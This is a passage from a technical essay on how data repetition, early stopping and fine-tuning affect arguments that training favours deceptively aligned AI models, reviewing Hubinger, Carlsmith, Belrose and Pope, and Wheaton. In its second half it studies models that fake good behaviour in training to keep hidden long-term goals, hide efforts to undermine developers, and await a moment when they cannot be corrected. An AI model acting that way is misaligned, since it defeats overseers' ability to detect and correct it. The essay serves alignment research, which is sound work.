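where *R* is the number of epochs, *N* the number of parameters and *U* the number of different tokens. Compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, repetition raised the loss roughly in proportion to *z*. Doubling the network on the same corpus doubles *z*, but doubling the corpus as well leaves it unchanged. When Chai and Xiong gave every network 2.5 different tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on general web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4, from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion.

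They also measured how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one. If a network trained for four epochs on one billion tokens does as well as it would after one epoch on 3.1 billion, the three billion repeated tokens helped as much as 2.1 billion fresh ones, so each was worth 0.7 of a fresh token. Tokens in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

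Developers often repeat only their best text. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, used up to seven repetitions of code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text, and filled the rest of each run with fresh web pages. Larger networks trained on proportionally more text, always over 100 tokens per parameter. Held-out loss was lowest at around five repetitions for mathematics and at fewer for the other three domains. The best number of repetitions rose slightly with network size and hardly depended on how much distinct text the domain had.

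The two studies disagree about which kinds of text can be repeated with less harm. Li and colleagues found that domains with lower loss benefited from more repetitions (correlation −0.94). But when Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter network on one source at a time, repetition did more harm on predictable text. After 16 epochs, loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while loss on books hadn't risen at all. The experiments measured different trade-offs, since repeating a domain in Li and colleagues' mixture also replaced some web text. Because of this difference, and because the correlation comes from only four domains, neither result is a safe general rule yet.

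### Why the best stopping point comes before an exact fit

A developer who stops training at the lowest held-out loss stops well before interpolation. Suppose "mat" ends 80% of all cat sentences and "sofa" the rest, and nothing in a sentence predicts which. A network gets its lowest expected loss on new sentences, 0.50 nats, by giving "mat" a probability of 0.8. It can get a lower loss on its training sentences by linking each recorded ending to an accidental detail, such as the cat's name. If it gives every recorded ending a probability of 0.99, its training loss falls to 0.01 nats.

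The same details now make the model overconfident about new sentences. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to "mat" in 80% of them and to "sofa" in the rest, regardless of the true ending. Its top choice is then right 68% of the time, and its held-out loss is 1.48 nats. Fitting the training sentences exactly has nearly tripled the loss on new ones.

A real network learns general patterns and accidental details at the same time. Held-out loss is lowest when the harm from learning more details equals the benefit from learning more patterns. At that point, the network can still lower its training loss by learning more details. In Yang and colleagues' runs, training loss was still falling when held-out loss began to rise.

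Lack of capacity doesn't explain the early minimum. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 680-million-parameter network could store about 2.4 billion bits. Networks a quarter of that size reached a held-out loss of about 3.9 nats, or 5.6 bits, per token on the same 100-million-token corpus. Storing everything such a network couldn't predict would take roughly 560 million bits, less than a quarter of the larger network's capacity. Yet the larger network's held-out loss was lowest after six epochs, compared with the roughly 250 epochs that Morris and colleagues used for memorization.

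Released models repeat their data only a few times, which leaves them further from an exact fit. At 2 bits per token, the text that Loopie-20B trained on four times contains 16 times as much information as its weights could hold.

A developer could ignore held-out loss and keep training. Chen and colleagues continued to 100 epochs, and held-out loss rose steadily after the sixteenth, so the network became a worse language model as it came closer to fitting its training data exactly. Changing the text slightly on each pass meant that the network rarely had to make exactly the same prediction twice. Replacing 15% of the input tokens at random moved the minimum held-out loss from epoch 16 to epoch 28 and lowered it from 4.02 to 3.84 nats.

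Even if networks fit the data much more closely, the outcome would still depend on more than the data and a shared prior. Yang and colleagues trained 20 networks with different seeds on the same 20 million tokens and averaged their predictions. The part of the loss that averaging could remove stayed nearly constant for the first 1,000 updates, or six to seven epochs, then grew about tenfold by epoch 40. As the networks fitted the same text more closely, their predictions on new text became less alike. This is compatible with many hypotheses fitting the data, but it counts against the low path dependence in Hubinger's argument.

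The order of repetition matters too. Chai and Xiong trained networks on the same billion tokens for the same number of epochs, either by going through the whole corpus each time or by repeating each part several times before moving on. Held-out loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher with the second order, although the exact-fit set would be the same for both.

### Fine-tuning on small sets

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on prompts paired with good responses, and developers usually compute the loss only on the responses. If no prompt appears with two different responses, no context has two recorded continuations, and the proof that rules out zero loss on a pretraining corpus doesn't apply. So the exact-fit set for fine-tuning data can be non-empty, at least in the limit as the model becomes certain of every recorded token.

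The datasets can also be tiny compared with the model. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions and other reasoning examples of at most 10,000 tokens each. A set of 1,600 examples therefore has at most 16 million tokens, or 32 million bits at 2 bits per token. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold nearly 800 times as much.

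The main comparison kept the number of updates at 51,200 and used one example per update, so a run could see 51,200 examples once, 1,600 examples 32 times, or something in between. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. Training token accuracy is the share of response tokens that the model's top choice matched, measured on a sample of the training set. Benchmark accuracy is the average over two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

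| Epochs | Different examples | Training token accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% |

Like zero classification error, 100% token accuracy is a weaker condition than interpolation, but training loss also approached zero in these runs. They are the clearest case of a large language model fitting its training examples almost exactly.

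Held-out loss rose substantially with more epochs, as it does when developers repeat pretraining text for too long. But benchmark accuracy kept improving until the model had nearly memorized its training examples. A developer who judges a reasoning model by the problems it solves therefore has a reason to train far past the point of lowest held-out loss.

Much of the improvement came from the model learning to end its answers within the 30,000-token limit. It did so for only 24% of answers after one epoch on 51,200 examples, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs on a smaller set. Too many epochs can also hurt performance. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best after 8 epochs, scoring 29.1% on the benchmarks. After 128 epochs it scored 12.4%, although its token accuracy on the training examples was 100%.

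Few large releases repeat their fine-tuning data this often. Kopiczko and colleagues list two epochs over more than 2 million examples for Olmo 3 and two or three epochs for DeepSeek-R1. s1 and LIMO, two research projects with much smaller sets of worked solutions, used 5 and 15 epochs. Token accuracy in the experiments depended mainly on the number of epochs, not the number of examples. If this also holds for Olmo 3's full dataset, the model's top choice would still be wrong for about a fifth of response tokens after two epochs. LIMO's 15 epochs would bring a model close to an exact fit.

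### The pretrained model as the prior

An exact fit to 1,600 responses is weak evidence of how a model will answer other prompts, because those answers depend heavily on the weights from which fine-tuning started. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and fits the fine-tuning data whenever *a* + 2*b* = 10. Gradient descent on the squared error changes *b* twice as fast as *a*, because *b* has twice the effect on the sum, and stops once the model fits.

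| Weights (*a*, *b*) after pretraining | Weights after fine-tuning | 2*a* − *b*, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (4, 3) | 5 |
| (5, 0) | (6, 2) | 10 |

All three fine-tuned models fit the data exactly, but they still give different answers to other prompts that depend on 2*a* − *b*, because fine-tuning hasn't changed that quantity. Pretraining acted as a prior by determining which of the fitting solutions fine-tuning would reach.

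In a large network, many prompts depend on the same weights, so fine-tuning on some prompts can change the answers to others. Which fitting solution is closest to the pretrained model also depends on how one measures distance, and Adam doesn't follow the straight path in this example. The pretrained model is therefore only roughly like the centre of a prior, but this prior differs greatly from the random-weight prior that Mingard and colleagues studied. After pretraining, a hypothesis that requires little change to the model has an advantage, even if another fitting hypothesis has a shorter description.

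Several results suggest that fine-tuning on reasoning examples mostly changes how models use abilities they already have. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues found that models trained on solutions with wrong final answers often did at least as well as models trained on solutions with right ones. With 16 epochs, the models trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on the 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 37.3% for the others. They can't have learned the right answers from solutions that didn't contain them, but the comparison doesn't show that correctness is irrelevant, because the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems.

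*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) tested repetition on a base model that already solved 94.7% of a set of competition problems. Sheikh fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to other problems, so the training taught it nothing new. One version trained about eight times on each of 579 solutions, and another trained once on each of 4,480. Both received the same number of updates and then solved about 95% of the competition problems.

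Sheikh next trained each version for one epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The version that had seen 4,480 solutions once stayed at about 95%, but the one that had repeated 579 solutions fell to 86.0%, and to 59.3% with a shorter round of the same instructions at three times the learning rate. A third version, which had seen the same 579 problems just as often but with a new solution each time, lost nothing. The damage therefore came from repeating the same texts rather than from the small number of problems.

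Five updates of reasoning training brought back almost all the lost accuracy, so the later training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it. The recovery was possible partly because Sheikh trained only a small added set of weights and left the pretrained ones unchanged. Accuracy consistently fell, but the size of the drop varied widely between runs. On an artificial skill that the base model couldn't perform within a limited number of tokens, repetition mainly made the model learn less. Treating the pretrained model as a prior works best when fine-tuning draws on something the model can already do.

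Sheikh's two versions scored almost the same before the later training, so test accuracy did not reveal a real difference between them. The experiment also shows that a good fit guarantees little about later stages of training. Mixing in a small share of the original solutions (6.25%) prevented the damage in a gentler round of instruction training, but a developer who adapts a released model may not have its original fine-tuning data.

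### Where the approximation holds

Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs has no fixed dataset to fit. The model writes responses, the training process scores them, and each update changes the responses the model will write next. The prompts may stay the same, but the model has no recorded responses to reproduce.

Training on a fixed dataset doesn't necessarily make a model generalize worse. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning generalized as well as reinforcement learning when both methods used the same total number of responses.

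The exact-fit set is a fair approximation after supervised fine-tuning for roughly 16 or more epochs on a small, consistent set of examples. It describes the model's responses to those examples before any further training. After only two or three epochs on a large set of examples, a near-best set with a stated tolerance is a better description. Pretraining that ends near the lowest held-out loss doesn't reach an exact fit, whether the developer uses the corpus once or several times, except on licences and other passages with many copies in the corpus.

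## What happens to the arguments that training favours deceptive models?

Arguments that training favours deceptive models depend to different degrees on the assumption that training produces a model that fits the data exactly. Some rank finished models that all perform perfectly in training, so they work only if training rules out all other models. Others follow the steps by which a model might become deceptive, and those steps matter more when a run ends early.

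### Counting goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training. An *internally aligned* model has the developer's objective built into it. A *corrigibly aligned* model has a pointer, which is a rule for finding out what the developer wants, and acts on what it finds. A *deceptively aligned* model has neither, only some other long-term goal. Hubinger compares the pointer to a duckling's rule of treating the first thing it sees as its mother, which fails if the duckling sees a person first. A badly chosen pointer can fail similarly. He assumes that developers train on situations varied enough to expose every such mistake.

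His simplicity argument divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. All three kinds of model need roughly the same knowledge and procedure, so the argument compares only the number of bits needed to write the goal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has 100 bits of memory for its goal, and any unused bits can take any value.

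| Kind of model | Bits the goal needs | Bits left free | Possible settings of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | 60 | 40 | 10¹² |
| Corrigibly aligned | 40 | 60 | 10¹⁸ |
| Deceptively aligned | 20 | 80 | 10²⁴ |

The deceptive settings outnumber the corrigible ones by about a million to one. A prior that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit gives the same ratio, so the counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent here. If the developer's objective were more complicated, the aligned models would need more bits, but the deceptive model would still need only 20.

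A cruder goal could have more settings than any of the three. Hubinger describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for reaching a gold coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right. If "go right" takes 10 bits, it has about a thousand times as many settings as the deceptive goal, and only the requirement of perfect performance rules it out. If training stops while the model still makes errors, a crude goal that usually works could still result, and a model with such a goal need not be deceptive.

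Hubinger accepts that a deceptive model is slower, because it has to work out that behaving well serves its goal. He doubts that a preference for fast computation will prevent deception, since larger networks do more computation and perform better. He also cites an experiment on translation in which the smallest networks able to fit the training data exactly had the worst held-out loss. Larger networks also perform better in one-pass training, as the Chinchilla scaling law reflects. The translation result doesn't apply there, because a network that trains once on a corpus too large for it never fits the data exactly.

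### A strict count and a hazy one

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the counting argument more closely in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), where he calls deceptive models schemers. In the version he calls strict, a non-deceptive model needs one of a few specific goals to do well in training, such as getting gold coins or getting reward, while a deceptive model can do well with almost any long-term goal. According to this argument, SGD will probably select a deceptive model because more deceptive models than non-deceptive ones do well in training.

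Carlsmith doubts the last step, because it treats SGD as equally likely to select any model in the count. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide to where he ate. Carlsmith also shows that training could easily overcome a large count. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive goals for every non-deceptive one, and each update at least halves the number of goals still in contention. Then 100 updates would offset the difference, and the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run had about 447,000 updates.

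This example assumes that the updates can distinguish between the goals. If two models with different goals behave identically on a batch, their losses on that batch provide no evidence about which goal is present, no matter how many batches follow.

The strict argument requires high reward, not a perfect score, so it already counts a near-best set of models. Which class of models is larger can still depend on the tolerance, meaning how far below the best score a model can fall and still be counted. The argument also needs SGD to be equally likely to pick any model in the set, and a short run from particular starting weights has no tendency to do that.

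Carlsmith puts more weight on what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become deceptive and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training will avoid it. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled. The argument doesn't require a set of models that fit the data exactly, because a distribution over training runs can also contain many ways of becoming deceptive. But without a method for turning the number of ways into a probability, it is a much better reason to keep the possibility open than to expect deception by default.

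He also distinguishes two ways simplicity could help a deceptive model. SGD might prefer simple models even when they perform no better, which is the role of inductive bias in the exact-fit picture. Or a simpler goal might free parameters that the network can use to perform better. The second effect doesn't require the models to perform equally well, so it can occur in an unfinished run, but its importance depends on how much those parameters improve performance.

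### Equal outputs without zero loss

If a deceptive model gives the same outputs as an aligned model on the training data, the two have the same loss on every batch, whether that loss is zero or 1.9 nats per token. A defender of the arguments can therefore drop the assumption that training selects from the models that fit the data exactly, and compare only models with identical outputs on that data.

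This is the best repair available, but it guarantees a tie only at a given moment. SGD changes each weight according to the slope of the loss, which depends on how the network computes its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves. In the choice between "mat" and "sofa", the slope with respect to a weight *w* is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}.$$

Here *p* is the model's probability for "mat", and *y* is 1 if the sentence ends in "mat" and 0 if it ends in "sofa". The network converts the score *z* into *p*. Models with equal outputs have the same *p* − *y*, but their ∂*z*/∂*w* can differ.

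Suppose one cat model uses a single weight as its score, and another uses the product of two weights. Both start with a score of 1 and train on a sentence ending in "mat" with a learning rate of 1.

| | One weight, *z* = *w* | Two weights, *z* = *ab* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | *w* = 1 | *a* = *b* = 1 |
| Probability of "mat" before the update | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Weights after the update | *w* = 1.27 | *a* = *b* = 1.27 |
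| Probability of "mat" after the update | 0.78 | 0.83 |

One update breaks the tie. But if both models had started with a score of 10, they would have given "mat" a probability of 0.99995, and the update would have changed either probability by less than a ten-millionth. A model that interpolates its data has *p* − *y* near zero on every example, so its slopes are also near zero, whatever its internal structure. The tie therefore persists at interpolation, which is the case the exact-fit picture describes.

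A language model's training never reaches that state. Even a model that perfectly matched the source of its text would keep receiving updates. If half of all cat sentences end in "mat", the best probability to give "mat" is 0.5. At that probability the average gradient is zero, but each sentence still changes the weights, and the change differs between models with different internals.

The equations don't show whether breaking the tie would favour an aligned or a deceptive model. Hubinger argues that a deceptive model acts on everything it understands about the training objective, so better understanding would improve its behaviour immediately. An aligned model with a fixed pointer might need a separate correction. But a deceptive model's good behaviour depends on extra reasoning, which updates to other parts of the network could disrupt.

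Gradient noise might favour the deceptive model. If errors in an aligned model's goal affect its predictions, noise in the weights that hold the goal raises its loss. A deceptive model's final goal may not affect its training behaviour, so noise in the weights that hold that goal would not raise its loss. The effect depends on how a network stores its goals, which we can't learn from the quadratic examples.

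Hubinger also makes the stronger argument that once a model is deceptive, training will no longer change its final goal, except through regularization, because the model behaves well whether that goal involves gold coins or stamps. This doesn't require zero loss, since if changing a weight leaves every training output unchanged, the slope of the loss for that weight is exactly zero, however high the loss is.

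However, the weights that encode the goal must then do nothing else that affects predictions. If some of them also help to predict chemistry papers, updates on chemistry papers will change them, and the goal may change too. These changes can continue until training stops, whereas in a network that interpolates its data, the updates shrink towards zero.

Regularization could also matter more than Hubinger's brief exception suggests. The weights that encode a goal would nearly vanish over a run with DeepSeek's weight decay if no other updates maintained them. If they all shrank together, the goal might weaken without changing in content. If the shrinkage began to harm the model's good behaviour, the loss would rise and training would correct the behaviour. That correction would preserve some reason to behave well, but not necessarily the same goal.

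### The counting argument for overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize the strict counting argument with a parody that predicts overfitting. In the parody, a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. There are therefore more possible networks that overfit than generalize, so SGD should select one that overfits. Because real networks usually generalize, Belrose and Pope conclude that this form of argument is unsound.

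The main example is an experiment in which a network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit all 992 training problems. A function chosen uniformly at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the other problems right, but trained networks do far better.

SGD can also reach solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained an image classifier with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on separate images. The networks classified almost all their training images correctly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD passed through the same region of weights and ended at a network that also fitted the training images but had 98.5% test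 accuracy.

These results are strong evidence that SGD does not sample uniformly from the functions that fit the data. They all concern networks that fit their training examples, so they are evidence about inductive bias under the assumptions of the exact-fit picture.

Networks trained in one pass avoid overfitting in large part because they keep seeing fresh data. Suppose a network trains once on a million randomly chosen addition problems. Halfway through, a table of every problem seen so far would cover at most 0.5% of the possible problems, so it would help with very few of the remaining ones, while learning to add would help with all of them. Inductive bias still affects how quickly the network learns addition, but the loss already favours addition over memorization.

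For this reason, the good held-out loss of pretrained models adds little to Belrose and Pope's case. Also, a network that has memorized old text does badly on new text from the same source, but a deceptive model can do as well as an aligned one on both, because its behaviour differs only in situations that training doesn't cover. When developers fine-tune for many epochs on a small dataset, memorization can once more lower the training loss, so evidence about which fitting solution SGD finds becomes relevant again.

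Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A die lands about equally often on each of its six sides, but not at every angle. This objection also applies to the hazy argument, to the extent that it relies on even weighting, and doesn't depend on whether training reaches an exact fit.

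### Counting programs or weights

Hubinger replied in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay that a sound argument counts programs or settings of the weights rather than functions. A simple rule uses little memory, and the unused memory can hold anything, so many more programs implement the rule than a long table of exceptions.

In the addition example, each answer is one of 19,999 possible sums and takes 14.3 bits to store, so a table of 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, it leaves 13,200 more bits free than the table does, so there are 2^13,200 times as many ways to fill the remaining memory. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalize, and the parody no longer refutes the counting argument.

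Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed that people who make counting arguments usually don't mean to count functions, noting that they talk about complexity and bits. But he considered the written arguments, including Hubinger's talk, too vague to establish much on their own. Belrose responded that a claim about how many weight settings lead to deception is a substantive empirical claim that could easily be false. Hubinger himself said it is hard to connect a realistic prior over a network's weights to a property like deception.

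Counting weight settings brings the argument closer to the volumes that Mingard and colleagues compared and to Bayesian free energy, but it doesn't show that one-pass training picks models in proportion to those volumes. Carlsmith explains that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights implement. Code length and volume agreed by construction in the invented memory of 100 bits, but someone would have to demonstrate that they agree in a real network.

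Belrose and Pope suggest that the actual biases of neural networks make deception less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a deceptive model must change its behaviour sharply when it detects an opportunity. If networks also learn such gradual functions earlier in training, stopping training early would strengthen this bias. But a small change in wording can greatly change what a language model should predict, so this general tendency doesn't rule out a sharp response to a particular cue.

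Later commenters on the essay raised a related experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Moving the coin away from the right-hand edge in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough for the agent to learn to go for the coin. Many strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, so the result counts against treating all fitting goals as equally likely. The experiment has limited relevance to deception because the agent had no representation of being in training. A model with one could collect the coin during training as a means to almost any long-term goal.

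### How much slack training leaves

Carlsmith's *On "slack" in training* uses *slack* to mean the room that training leaves for models that earn less than the maximum reward. With little slack, even a small disadvantage makes a kind of model unlikely to result. With more slack, such models remain plausible outcomes, and it's harder to predict which kind training will produce. Low slack doesn't guarantee the intended goal, because if that goal is coins and they are the only gold objects in training, a model that pursues anything gold can also earn full reward.

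A deceptive model has to do reasoning that other models don't. Carlsmith lists deciding to behave well in training, checking whether it is safe to stop, and possibly hiding attempts to undermine its developers. Slack in training can help such a model because training could then leave the extra reasoning in place. It could also leave in place the flaws of an imperfect but non-deceptive model, such as one that sometimes follows its curiosity when it should be helping a scientist.

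Carlsmith roughly compares the computation a deceptive model uses for extra reasoning with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. If deciding to behave well takes 10 of a network's 10,000 sequential steps, it uses 0.1% of the computation. He assumes that representing a more complicated goal takes at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. On these figures, the extra reasoning uses a larger share of the model's resources than the simpler goal saves. The estimate is less reliable for a model that can do this reasoning in parallel with other work or remember its earlier decision.

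The Chinchilla scaling law shows roughly how small these effects are. The part of Chinchilla's loss that depends on model size is 0.08 nats, with a fitted exponent of 0.34. If losing 0.1% of the computation were as harmful as losing 0.1% of the parameters, the loss would rise by about 0.00003 nats per token. Stopping Chinchilla's training run 900 million tokens early would raise it by the same amount. The benefit of the simpler goal would be a thousand times smaller, equivalent to about 900,000 tokens of training. This comparison gives only the rough scale, because the scaling law describes how well a model predicts text, not how much reward it gets.

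Carlsmith says such differences could easily be lost in the noise from other factors, including how early training stops, and these numbers support him. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, a Bayesian would count the extra reasoning as about 40 million nats of evidence against the deceptive model. But gradient descent can fail to learn something even when it gives a small, consistent advantage, as the rare skill example showed.

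Carlsmith tentatively thinks that pretraining leaves less slack than reinforcement learning fine-tuning. This seems right for common patterns in text, since each update includes many examples of them and errors on them quickly raise the loss. But an unfinished run can leave a lot of slack for an advantage as small as the ones he estimates. The amount of slack therefore depends on the size and frequency of the difference as well as the stage of training.

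Scarce capacity works against deception in another way, because many circuits compete for the same weights. If the model can already predict the next token without reasoning about surviving training, a circuit for that reasoning doesn't help and uses weights that could improve other predictions.

Belrose and Pope make a similar point about Hubinger's separation of the goal from the machinery that pursues it. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that this separation takes extra capacity because the machinery has to keep information useful for goals the system doesn't have. When capacity is scarce, specialized machinery may predict better.

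But a model could develop some of the components of deception for other reasons. A model that predicts novels and news reports needs to represent people who hide their intentions, and a model that predicts machine-learning papers needs to know about training. Scarcity makes a model less likely to develop reasoning that doesn't lower the loss, but it doesn't remove these components, which help with prediction. A later stage of training could reuse them.

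Carlsmith leans towards less slack, because it gives developers more confidence about the kind of model they will get. He thinks it would be wishful to rely on loose training to produce good goals when the reward favours bad ones. His point also applies to unfinished pretraining, because stopping early weakens the prediction that training will produce a deceptive model without assuring that it will produce an aligned one.

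### The order in which goals and understanding form

David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023), bases his argument on the order in which a model acquires the four properties it needs to be deceptive. It must have goals, care about outcomes beyond the current training episode, understand what its developers want, and know that it is in training and that its behaviour affects later updates. Wheaton calls the last property situational awareness.

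Wheaton considers long-term goals and situational awareness unlikely to develop in pretraining. Pretraining scores each prediction against text that already exists, so the model gets no credit for making a worse prediction now to gain something later. Neither trait leads a model to behave well in training without the other. Since gradient descent responds to small changes in each weight, Wheaton argues that it would not favour developing either one first.

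The two properties resemble the two-part circuit, in which one part can grow once training on different text has strengthened the other. Hubinger's account allows for this with situational awareness, since he expects language models to learn many facts about training from machine-learning papers. But a model could know those facts without knowing that they apply to itself, and he thinks it's unclear when knowing this would improve a pretrained model's predictions.

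Long-term goals face a further obstacle. If good behaviour in training benefits only a model whose goal extends at least 100,000 updates ahead, then extending the goal from 10 updates to 11 doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the loss has zero slope in that direction. Gradient descent would lengthen the goal only if intermediate extensions brought smaller benefits or something else favoured longer goals.

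Wheaton expects that during fine-tuning, models will understand the developers' objective before they form long-term goals of their own. Pretraining has already taught them about following directions and ethics, and developers state what they want in the prompt. If a model understands the objective but doesn't fully act on it, updates can connect its actions to that understanding. He argues that an imperfect understanding is enough, because a model that can't distinguish its own goal from the developers' objective has no reason to pretend.

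Hubinger reaches the opposite conclusion for the case of high path dependence. He assumes that a model starts with *proxies*, rough goals such as going right, while it is still learning about the world. For the model to become internally aligned, training must perfect these proxies before the model understands the training process. He considers this unlikely because each further correction to a proxy helps less, so some updates will also improve the model's understanding of the world.

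At some point, the model's understanding of what its developers want becomes more accurate than its proxies. Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to the developers' objective, but getting the pointer right may take many corrections. Hubinger thinks it is easier to turn the proxies into long-term goals. Because the model can already plan, it would then do whatever training rewards and immediately perform as well as its understanding allows.

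Hubinger replied to Wheaton that the order of these developments is probably very important, at least when path dependence is high. They disagree about which change gradient descent can make first. A change that is easy to describe, such as "make this goal long-term", may require many coordinated changes to the weights. If the loss doesn't fall until all of them are in place, the path isn't short for gradient descent. If partial changes help on some tasks, Wheaton's obstacle is weaker.

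Neither argument needs a set of models that fit the training data exactly. The order in which a model learns things matters more when training stops early, because later updates may not have time to undo an early result. If Hubinger's path to deception is the shortest, early stopping favours it over the paths to alignment. But early stopping can also leave a model at the starting point all three of his paths share, where it has rough proxies and neither an aligned nor a deceptive goal. Hubinger leaves this outcome out of his comparison because he assumes the model performs perfectly by the end of training.

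The experiments on the order of learning can't settle this dispute, because they didn't measure motivations. Evidence that models understand the developers' objective before they plan over long periods would support Wheaton's case only if training updates then connected that understanding to what the models try to do.

Hubinger makes another argument based on how far training must move the weights, this time about developers who catch a deceptive model and train it to stop. Replacing the model's goal could require a large change, while making it more cautious about revealing the goal could require only a small one, so he expects training to make the small change. This argument doesn't assume that training selects from a set of models that fit the data exactly either, but it does rely on the unproven assumption that greater caution is the smaller change in the weights.

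### After pretraining and during deployment

In his talk, Hubinger guesses that future pretrained language models won't be deceptive, mainly because predicting text is a simple objective. By his simplicity argument, training favours deception only when the developers' objective is complicated, and he expects fine-tuning on human feedback to provide a more complicated one. He later said he is most worried about deception that arises after pretraining.

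Evidence about one-pass pretraining therefore can't refute his overall conclusion, but it does change the argument he needs. With the pretrained model as the prior, he has to compare how easily training can turn that model into an aligned or a deceptive one, rather than how briefly each goal can be described.

The behavioral selection model is a better starting point for analyzing reinforcement learning than the set of hypotheses that fit the data exactly. The model needs a prior, and Hubinger's claim about complicated objectives could supply part of it, but he would still have to show that the claim holds for changes to a pretrained network.

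His other defence concerns *online learning*, in which developers keep updating a model after they deploy it. A questioner suggested that the talk was mainly about training on independent examples from a fixed source. Hubinger answered that online learning changes little, because at some point the model will be able to take a catastrophic action that the developers can't correct in time. His argument treats everything before that point as training and everything after it as deployment. An aligned model and a deceptive one can behave identically before that point.

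This defence works for the claim that deceptive and non-deceptive models behave the same way in training. It can also apply to one-pass pretraining, because each batch is new and the models need only have equal loss, not zero loss. More updates alone can't expose a deceptive model that always behaves well while the developers can still correct it.

But a longer period of learning gives models with different internals more time to diverge. Two models that behave identically today can respond differently to the next update, and the tie between them then lasts only if they still perform equally well in new situations. Hubinger's boundary marks when a difference in goals becomes dangerous, but the two goals may not both last until then, and we don't know in which direction updates would change them.

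The table compares the arguments under three replacements for the exact-fit set. The last column covers unfinished training runs, where the starting weights, the order of learning and the stopping point all affect the result.

| Argument | Near-best set | Bayesian weighting | Distribution over training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs mean equal loss | Survives | Survives, with the prior ratio unchanged | Survives at each moment, but updates can break the tie |
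| Hubinger's simplicity count | Weakened, because simpler models that make errors also qualify | Survives only if the prior over weights favours deceptive models | Needs evidence that training reaches those models more often |
| Carlsmith's strict count | Depends on the tolerance and on what one counts | Needs a prior that weights the counted models evenly | Fails without evidence that training selects them evenly |
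| Carlsmith's hazy count | Survives as a reason for uncertainty | Survives as a reason for uncertainty | Survives as a reason for uncertainty |
| Belrose and Pope's parody | Tells against an even count of functions | Tells against an even prior over functions | Adds little for one-pass training, but more for repeated data |
| Cost of deceptive reasoning | Too small to matter at a tolerance of 0.1 nats | Can matter greatly over a large corpus | May be lost in the noise, though scarce capacity still counts against it |
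| Wheaton's order of development | Has no role, because the set ignores order | Has no role with a fixed prior | Survives, but depends on which properties form first |
| Hubinger's path to deception | Has no role, because the set ignores order | Has no role with a fixed prior | Survives, but depends on whether the path is short for gradient descent |
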